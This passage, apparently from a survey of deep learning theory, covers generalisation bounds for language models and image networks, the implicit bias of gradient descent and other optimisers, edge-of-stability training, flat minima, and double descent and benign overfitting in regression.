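Language models pose a further technical problem because their usual loss, the number of bits needed to encode the next token given the model's predictions, has no upper limit as the probability assigned to the correct token approaches zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Lotfi and colleagues, caps this loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction. Its bound for a compressed model the size of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), computed from the training documents alone, is about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing.

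That model produced poor text because it was so strongly compressed. A second paper by Lotfi's group in 2024 counts tokens as data points, whereas the first counted documents. Because training sets contain far more tokens than documents, much milder compression is enough, and the bounds extend to versions of LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights that have been quantised, meaning each weight is stored with fewer bits. However, the theorem bounds a narrower kind of test loss, which averages over new next tokens in contexts from the training set and does not cover entirely new documents.

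Finzi and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to compute-optimal models, which balance model size and training data to get the lowest loss from a computing budget. A common rule is 20 training tokens per weight. If each weight takes 4 bits, the description comes to 0.2 bits per training token, and the simple compression formula gives an allowance of about 0.26 times the range of the loss, whatever the model's size. Finzi and colleagues then used a sharper inequality that takes the variance of the loss into account. With it, the bound on the gap shrinks as models grow, because larger models have a less variable loss and lose less accuracy when quantised. The bound again applies to quantised models and next-token loss, and needs no held-out data.

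Describing a whole language model takes far more bits than describing only how it changes after pre-training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore treat the pre-trained model as given and count only the bits in the update. They study models that learn from automatic checks of their answers, for example in mathematics and programming. By their theorem, with 10,000 training prompts, the update must fit in about 270 bits to give an allowance of 0.1, even with many sampled answers per prompt. They train a strong teacher as usual, then train a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and quantise those numbers. The bounds cover the student's accuracy on new prompts from the same source, and lie within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of the fine-tuned models. The student keeps 84–97% of the accuracy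 of ordinary fine-tuning.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the error of the chosen prompt. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt after reading a short description of the task. For detecting hate speech, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a description length of 17 nats under this prior. The best bound on its error rate was 47% at 90% confidence, while its measured test error was 11%. A longer prompt, optimised for training accuracy, had a description length of 83 nats and a vacuous bound. It had a lower training error than the short prompt (9% compared with 13%) but a higher test error (14% compared with 11%). This is what we would expect if prompts with shorter descriptions generalise better, though it is only one task.

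In all of these cases, the bound depends on a pre-trained model that already works well, or else covers a modified copy of the network. Bazinet and colleagues extend the guarantee to the original. They train a simple surrogate that has a good bound of its own, then measure how often the surrogate and the original disagree on new inputs. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

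error of original ≤ bound for surrogate + measured disagreement + sampling allowance

They apply this to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews. The extra inputs need no labels when the loss is the error rate, but some other losses require labelled data. How close the bound is to the true loss depends on how closely a certifiable surrogate can match the original model.

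In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) also give a bound that covers original models. Their surrogate is the model with a sparse autoencoder inserted, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They use one set of text to identify which features are regularly used, then compute the bound on 70,000 other sequences of 32 tokens.

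| Bits per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss with the autoencoder inserted | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Measured difference from the original model | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Allowance for features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Allowance for complexity | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Total bound, with a small sampling term | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Almost half of each bound is the allowance for complexity, which is supposed to reflect how few features the model uses. But GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, so it is hardly sparse. The formula also overcounts, adding about 24,600 nats for choosing the pool when specifying the 186 features left out takes about 1,100. Because the model, autoencoder and pool were all fixed before the 70,000 sequences were drawn, Hoeffding's inequality applies to GPT-2 directly, with an allowance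 of less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this simpler bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation. It is hard to see what theirs explains, since the proof does not need the complexity allowance that makes up nearly half of it.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error rate of a trained network without changing the network. The method divides the space of images into 200 cells and adds to the training error an allowance that depends on how many training images fall in each cell. For a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the bound is 30% and the measured error rate is 20%. This version of the bound uses the ImageNet validation images to place the cells.

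The guarantee cannot be right as stated. The allowance is the same for all 30 networks in the paper, 26.5 percentage points with these cells and 36.7 with cells placed at random. Inception v3 fitted random ImageNet labels with a training error of 4.8%, so with random cells the guarantee would limit its test error to 41.5%. Its actual test error was 99.9%. The proof seems to go wrong where it fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples as independent draws. The examples are no longer independent once we know which model training produced, because the model was fitted to them.

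### Does a tight bound explain anything?

A valid compression bound can establish that a network has captured a regularity in the labels. If a 1,440-bit description fits 50,000 true labels well, luck is an unlikely explanation. This is more than a held-out test can establish. The bound does not explain why training finds functions with short descriptions. Zhu and colleagues rely on this omission when they search with a large teacher network but count only the small student's description length in the bound.

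An explanation of why a compressed network generalises may not carry over to the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear task, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the classifier that training produced. This limit applies even though the compression bound is one-sided, because Hoeffding's inequality is symmetric and the two-sided version is almost the same size. Bazinet and colleagues can certify the original network by measuring its disagreement with the compressed one on new inputs. However, this only observes that the two models agree, which is part of what we wanted to explain.

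If the quantity inside a bound governs generalisation, it should at least rise and fall with the generalisation gap when experimenters change the training settings. Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and checked whether some 40 complexity measures ranked the networks in the order of their gaps. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked them backwards. Measures of flatness, meaning how far the weights can move before training performance suffers, did better, which is consistent with PAC-Bayes theory. However, a good ranking does not show that flatness causes generalisation.

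A quantity can also correlate with test error almost automatically. Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.986 across six networks between test error and what they call alignment. They calculate alignment by adding up the network's errors on validation images in each cell, so it is largely another measurement of test error.

Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained function can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. The same training set and trained function can arise when the function is right on every input and when the labels of unseen inputs are random. The bound is the same in both cases, so if it is high enough to hold in the second, it is far too high in the first. Letting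 the bound also depend on the algorithm does not solve the problem, because if an algorithm learns some distributions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. A tight guarantee for a network that generalises therefore requires an assumption about the task.

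## Which solution does gradient descent choose?

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches. The result also depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and the step size. Theorists call the tendency to reach some solutions over others implicit bias, because it comes from the training algorithm, not the loss. For linear models, we can work out this bias exactly.

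### The nearest solution

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example. With the squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the error times the input, so every step moves the weights parallel to (1, 2). Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 2). If the weights start at (3, 0), training adds 0.4 times (1, 2) to them and ends at (3.4, 0.8). Both models fit the example perfectly, but they predict 1 and 3.4 respectively for the new input (1, 0).

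With n examples, the gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error. Weights that start at zero therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs. Suppose training ends at a perfect fit w, and let w + v be any other perfect fit. Since both give the same prediction on every training input, v is perpendicular to all of those inputs, and hence to w. By Pythagoras,

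‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

so w is the fitting solution of smallest norm. From any other starting point, the same argument applied to the distance travelled shows that training ends at the fitting solution nearest the start. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, use a version of this argument as a warm-up for a harder problem. Random batches and momentum (which adds part of the previous step to each new one) do not change the result, because their steps are still combinations of training inputs. How well the smallest-norm solution predicts depends on the data.

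### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, no finite weights minimise these losses, because doubling the weights of a correct classifier always lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit, and the direction they grow in determines the predictions.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction. Write the labels as +1 or −1, and call yₙ w·xₙ the margin of example n. With the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss when margins are large, example n contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 5 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the ratio becomes about 22,000. Eventually only the examples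 closest to the boundary affect the direction, and the weights behave as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It is also what a support vector machine computes, an older method that looks for the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The theorem requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough fixed learning rate. The starting point no longer matters, unlike in least squares.

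Convergence is extremely slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the limit falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to continue training after the training error reaches zero. They illustrate it with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which the theorem does not cover:

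| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. This matches the theory, since larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident without making them more frequent. The evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy is weaker. Nearly all of the improvement in validation accuracy came before epoch 400, when the network still made a few training errors, and the last 2,000 epochs added 0.02 percentage points.

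Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers has this property if it has no bias terms. Because scaling up the weights raises every margin, Lyu and Li used the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of weights. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest margin. The best solution must satisfy these conditions, but much worse solutions can too.

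For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network. In practice, the normalised margin grows slowly. On MNIST with a constant learning rate, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, by which time the training loss was below 10^(−800).

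These theorems hold for random labels as well as true ones, so a tendency towards wide margins cannot by itself explain generalisation. The width of the margin that training achieves might explain it, but the margin-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested became looser with more data.

### Small starting weights and low rank

The architecture also affects the bias, even when it leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. To see this, keep the linear model from the first example but write each weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and train the u's and v's. If they all start at the same value α, the model starts at zero. Gradient flow then gives

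w₁ = 2α² sinh(k), w₂ = 2α² sinh(2k)

where k rises from zero until w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solution depends on the scale of the starting values:

| Starting value α | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

The gradient for each u is proportional to u, so growth compounds. From a tiny start, w₂ has the larger input and grows so much faster that it fits the example almost alone. The result is close to (0, 2.5), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. From a large start, no u or v changes by more than about half a percent, so the compounding is negligible, and the model behaves like the original one and ends at (1, 2). In 2020 Blake Woodworth and colleagues analysed this transition in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Theorists call training lazy when the weights barely need to change,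 and rich when they change substantially. Simon and colleagues describe a similar dependence in nonlinear networks, where scaling down the output promotes rich training.

After their warm-up, Gunasekar and colleagues turned to the larger problem of matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all the entries. Gradient descent on the entries, starting from zero, leaves every missing entry at zero. If we write the table as a product of two matrices and train those, we have a two-layer network without activation functions. Gunasekar and colleagues used this method to reconstruct 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 random linear measurements. It worked well when the starting values and steps were small, even though the two factors were large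 enough to produce matrices of any rank.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting values approach zero, gradient flow reaches the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in a matrix. They proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute, which includes models whose weights are squares, such as the model without the v's in the table above.

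Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. When many entries were observed, gradient descent found the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, as conjectured. The conjecture failed when few entries were observed, because gradient descent found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a smoothed count of the patterns in a matrix. Products of three or four matrices recovered the missing entries much better than products of two.

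Arora and colleagues explain this by how fast the singular values grow. In a product of N matrices, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its current size to the power 2 − 2/N. If one singular value is ten times as large as another and the loss gradient is equally strong for both, they grow at the same rate with a single matrix, but the larger grows 10 times as fast with two matrices and about 22 times as fast with three. Strong patterns therefore grow first, and training can finish before weak ones appear.

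Li, Luo and Lyu later disproved the conjecture with a 4 × 4 example in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020). Six entries are known, two equal to 1 and four equal to 100. A rank-2 matrix fits them with a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation converges to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

Perhaps some other norm would work. Razin and Cohen ruled this out, at least for matrix factorisation, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020). In a 2 × 2 matrix, let the two off-diagonal entries be 1, the bottom-right entry 0 and the top-left entry unknown. Suppose the starting product has a positive determinant, as about half of random starts do. With suitably balanced factors, gradient flow can never make the determinant negative, so

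w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁

As the fit improves, the right-hand side approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, which forces w₁₁ towards infinity. Once each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, |w₁₁| is at least 98. Every norm therefore grows without limit, even though setting w₁₁ to zero would keep them all small. Ordinary rank does not describe the bias either, since every exact fit has rank 2. But the effective rank falls towards 1, so a weaker version of the low-rank explanation still holds.

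A low-rank solution helps generalisation only when the true matrix has low rank. In these models we know whether it does, because the experimenter chose the matrix. For a nonlinear network trained on photographs, nobody has identified an equivalent of rank that is known to be low for the true labelling.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to their gradients. Other update rules lead to different solutions, even from the same start. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, starting at zero and taking small steps:

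| Update rule | Ends at | What it minimises here |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm |
| Change only the weight with the largest gradient | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights |
| Change every weight by the same amount | (1.67, 1.67) | largest absolute weight |

The rule in the last row uses only the sign of each gradient. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, behaves similarly when gradients are steady, because it divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Every weight then moves at roughly the same speed.

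Soudry and colleagues tested Adam on points in the plane after multiplying one coordinate by 20. After two million epochs, gradient descent had approached the Euclidean maximum-margin boundary, but Adam had not. We can estimate the difference from the four points closest to the boundary in the original data. After rescaling, two of them are at (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10), and the other two are their negatives, with the opposite label. For these points, the Euclidean maximum-margin direction is (1.5, 10), with a margin of 10.1. The sign rule favours the direction (1, 1), whose Euclidean margin is 8.1.

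In 2024 Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved that Adam approaches the sign rule's solution on separable data. They proved this for linear classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step, leaving out a small constant that Adam adds for numerical stability. In 2025 Baek, Song and Yun constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution instead when it uses one example per step.

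Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the averaged gradient of each layer's weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions but nearly equal singular values. If the gradient is 30 times as strong in one direction as in another, gradient descent learns the stronger one 30 times as fast, while Muon learns both at about the same speed. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that, for linear classifiers with several classes, Muon converges to the solution with the largest margin relative to the weight matrix's largest singular value (its spectral norm). This suggests that Muon favours a few strong patterns less than gradient descent does, though the theorem does not cover deep networks.

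There is no general reason to expect one of these biases to generalise best. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on a task whose best boundary is curved. Gradient descent produced a nearly straight boundary, and Adam came closer to the best one. If the best boundary were straight, gradient descent's bias towards straight boundaries would help.

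### What large steps do

Most of these theorems assume very small steps. To see what larger ones do, consider a single weight with the loss ½sw², where s is the curvature. The gradient is sw, so one step with learning rate η gives

w ← (1 − ηs)w

The weight converges to the minimum only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which requires s < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the weight jumps from side to side but converges. At 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps w is about 117 times its original size. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss.

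Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that engineers do not have to choose η so that the sharpness always stays below 2/η. They trained networks on full batches, using all of the data at every step, and tracked the sharpness. In the CIFAR-10 runs that Simon and colleagues reproduce, with three architectures and several learning rates, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. Nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

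There is a better explanation of why it stops rising. Alex Damian and colleagues called the mechanism self-stabilisation in 2022, and two variables are enough to show how it works. Take the loss ½yx² − cy, where c is a small positive constant. The curvature in the x direction is y, and the second term makes training increase y. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y + η(c − x²/2)

Once y exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows. When x² exceeds 2c, y begins to fall. It eventually drops below 2/η, and then x shrinks again. The two effects balance exactly when y = 2/η and x alternates between √(2c) and −√(2c). The oscillation thus reduces the curvature that caused it, which keeps training from diverging. In a real network, the loss can continue to fall in many other directions.

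Cohen and colleagues turned this into a prediction in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025). They average out the oscillations and describe the smooth path that remains. When there is one unstable direction, the path follows

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The extra term acts as a penalty on sharpness, and σ² has to be just large enough to stop S from rising above 2/η. In the two-variable example this gives σ² = 2c, which is exactly right. The equation therefore predicts the size of the oscillations as well as the path of the weights. Cohen and colleagues derived it informally, then compared it with full-batch training on several architectures, where they report high numerical accuracy. Simon and colleagues conclude that theorists now understand the learning rate in full-batch gradient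 descent, and that extending the equation fully to stochastic training is still to be done.

### Does low sharpness cause generalisation?

Larger steps keep sharpness lower, so they would improve generalisation if flat minima generalised better. Huang and Deng (2026) set out the case for flat minima in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Flat minima allow tighter PAC-Bayes bounds. The noise in SGD is also strongest in the sharpest directions, so it tends to push the weights out of sharp regions. SGD usually ends in flatter places than full-batch gradient descent with the same learning rate. These flatter and sharper places may lie in the same basin, since Nguyen (2019) proved in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* that all the global minima lie in one connected valley for a class of overparameterised networks.

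But sharpness depends on the weights used to represent a function as well as on the function itself. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Consider the network a·max(0, bx), with a and b positive, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The network fits the example whenever ab = 1, and the sharpness there is a² + b². With a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 100. Yet both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

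This example also shows that the learning rate can affect sharpness without affecting predictions. With η = 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a = 10 and b = 0.1, because the sharpness there is far above 20. It has to move to more balanced weights, which compute the same function.

We can avoid the objection by measuring sharpness relative to the size of each weight, so that rescaling has no effect. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such measures on networks including image models and fine-tuned language models. Sharpness often correlated with training settings, such as the learning rate, rather than with generalisation. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source than their training data.

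Interventions are more informative than correlations. In 2022 Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton changed the training settings and measured sharpness and test error. Larger learning rates reduced sharpness at every batch size, but with large batches they no longer improved generalisation. The same was true of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the network to keep its loss low even when the weights move slightly in the worst direction. Too much dropout reduced sharpness but made generalisation worse. So reducing sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is not enough to improve generalisation, though some other aspect of flatness might still matter.

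The theoretical results are similarly mixed. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma proved that the flattest solutions of two-layer ReLU networks generalise for some architectures and data distributions. For others, they found flattest solutions that do not, including cases where SAM still generalised. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), by Tongtong Liang and colleagues, proves that flatness limits the generalisation gap of two-layer ReLU networks. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the guarantee is weak for images.

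In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested whether networks need the noise in SGD to generalise well. Full-batch training of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, at first reached only about 75% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with almost 96% for SGD. They closed the gap by training for longer, limiting the size of the gradient and adding a penalty on its norm. Random batches are therefore not essential for good generalisation on this task. Flatness may still matter, because the penalty, which was designed to imitate a known effect of SGD, also discourages sharp regions.

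## How can a network fit noise and still predict well?

Implicit bias selects one function from those that fit the training data. If some labels are wrong, all of these functions reproduce the errors. Statistics textbooks warn against fitting the data this closely because of the bias–variance trade-off. Here "bias" means error from a model too simple for the real pattern, and "variance" means error from fitting chance features of the particular training set. As a model grows, bias falls and variance rises, so test error should fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve.

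### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with networks that kept their random first-layer weights and learned only the output weights. When several solutions fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As they added hidden units, test error fell and then rose in the familiar U shape until the network had 10,000 units, just enough to fit every example. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the network failed to classify new digits. With more units, test error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many units.

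The norm of the weights also peaked at the threshold. With 10,000 units, the network has only one way to fit the data, even if that requires large weights. Adding units allows more solutions, some with smaller weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves to ten points. A curve built from 40 random ReLU units had a scaled norm of about 695, compared with about 159 for one built from 4,000 units, which looked much smoother.

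Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 digits. The curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. A network with only about 50 hidden units has that many parameters. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also produced such a curve. Wilson traces the effect back at least to work by Manfred Opper, three decades before Belkin and colleagues' paper.

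Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks, including ResNet-18s of different widths trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. The test error of a single large network also fell, rose and fell again during training. To unify these cases, they define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Widening the network or training it for longer raises the complexity and can carry it past the peak. Adding examples can move a network back towards the peak, so more data can increase its test error.

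*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that label noise makes the double descent peak in test error higher and moves it to larger models, and that some tasks have no peak. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) finds that double descent over training time appears only above a critical level of label noise. Early stopping, which ends training when validation error stops improving, weakens double descent, so an engineer who has clean labels and stops early may never see it.

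### A formula for the peak

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose each of n examples has p independent features with variance 1, and each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Let g = p/n be the number of parameters per example, s the variance of the noise and r the squared norm of the true weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that as n and p grow with g fixed, its excess error approaches

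s·g/(1 − g) for g < 1

r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) for g > 1

The excess error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free answer on a new input. With s = 1 and r = 5:

| Parameters per example, g | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Error from lost signal | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 10.45 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

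When g is below 1, there are enough examples to determine every weight, so noise is the only source of error. Near g = 1, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, so fitting even a little noise in those directions requires very large weights.

Above g = 1, the solution is a combination of n training inputs in a space of p dimensions, so on average it captures only a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared norm of the true weights. But noise adds less error to predictions as g grows. When p is much larger than n, the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another and each has a squared length of about p. To fit an error e in one label, the solution adds e/p times that example's input to the weights. This changes the prediction for that example by e, but the prediction for a new input only by a random amount with variance e²/p. Over n examples, these variances add up to about s/g, close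 to the exact value of s/(g − 1).

The table also shows how more data can increase the error. With 1,000 features, going from 500 examples to 909 reduces g from 2 to 1.1 and triples the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect in detail.

Above the threshold, the second descent here only brings the error down to about 3.5, near g = 1.8, compared with 1 at g = 0.5 in the first descent. Predicting zero for every input gives an error of 5, and a very large model does hardly better. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm of the weights, has a lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every g if the penalty is well tuned. Double descent alone therefore does not explain why very large models work well.

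### When the second descent wins

In this formula, even the smallest model includes every feature that affects the label, so a larger model has no advantage. Hastie and colleagues change this assumption in two ways.

First, suppose that small models lack some of the relevant features, so that a model with g parameters per example misses a fraction (1 + g)^(−1.5) of the signal. With s = 1 and r = 5 again, the lowest error below the threshold is about 4.9, and the lowest error above it is about 4.3. The larger model predicts better, although neither does much better than predicting zero.

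The second change has a stronger effect. The label now depends on a few hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them, so extra features help average out the measurement noise. Past the threshold, error falls steadily as the number of features grows and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The best ridge penalty for very large models is then zero. Pixels in a photograph are probably closer to this case than to independent features, since a few objects and light sources determine many of them.

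Wilson connects the second descent to PAC-Bayes bounds. During the second descent, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible, so the bounds can fall along with the test error.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, asks when the minimum-norm fit can absorb all the noise at almost no cost. The answer depends on λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Leave out the k strongest directions and define two effective ranks for the rest:

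r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks simply count them. (r_k is unrelated to the r above.) Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. For true weights of bounded norm, the excess error vanishes as n grows if

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_{k*} → 0

The total variance must be small compared with the number of examples times the largest variance. There must be few strong directions and far more weak directions than examples, and no small group of the weak directions can dominate.

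Suppose we have 1,000 examples whose inputs have ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. The three ratios are then 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. The weak parts of the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, each with a squared length of 10, so the fit can absorb the noise there as before. This adds only about 0.001s to the error on new inputs. Estimating the ten strong weights adds about 0.01s, much as in ordinary regression with ten features. The model therefore predicts almost as well as if it had ignored the errors in the labels, even though it reproduces every wrong label.

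These conditions are strict. If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, the variances must decrease barely fast enough for their sum to be finite, and a power law such as 1/i² decreases too quickly.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), by Neil Mallinar and colleagues, describes three ways a method that fits noisy data exactly can behave as the amount of data grows. If overfitting is benign, test error approaches the best possible value. If it is catastrophic, a regression error grows without limit or a classifier does no better than chance. If it is tempered, test error settles between these extremes. For example, copying the label of the nearest training example leads to tempered overfitting. If 10% of training labels are wrong, the copied label is wrong about 10% of the time however much data there is, whereas with a benign method the wrong labels would have less and less effect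 on new predictions.

Mallinar and colleagues find that many practical networks trained to fit their data exactly are tempered. This agrees with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. A typical network that fits noise can still predict well, but the noise increases its test error.

Most of this theory concerns the Euclidean norm, so it may not carry over to optimisers that favour other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian, even for the well-studied solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

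### Sampling noise as regularisation

The minimum-norm fit has no explicit penalty, yet above the threshold it behaves as if it had one. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, explain this by comparing training on n examples with training on unlimited data. With unlimited data, a ridge penalty of strength κ multiplies the true weight in direction i by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which shrinks weak directions most. With n examples and a penalty of strength a, the average result is the same as with unlimited data and a larger penalty κ, which solves

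κ = a + (κ/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Atanasov and colleagues call this change from a to κ renormalisation, after a method in physics. They treat the sample covariance as the true covariance multiplied by random noise, and use the S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory, to calculate κ/a. When a is positive, test error (including label noise) is about (κ/a)² times training error.

The excess error is

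(B + sD) / (1 − D), where D = (1/n) Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²

Here B is the error that shrinkage alone would cause with unlimited data. For equal-variance features and no explicit penalty, this expression reproduces the formula by Hastie and colleagues. Below the threshold, κ = 0 and D = g. Above it, κ = g − 1 and D = 1/g. At the threshold there is no effective penalty and D = 1, so the denominator is zero and the error diverges. The second descent happens because κ grows as features are added past the threshold. In the example with a million weak directions, κ is about 0.01, so the strong weights shrink by only 1%.

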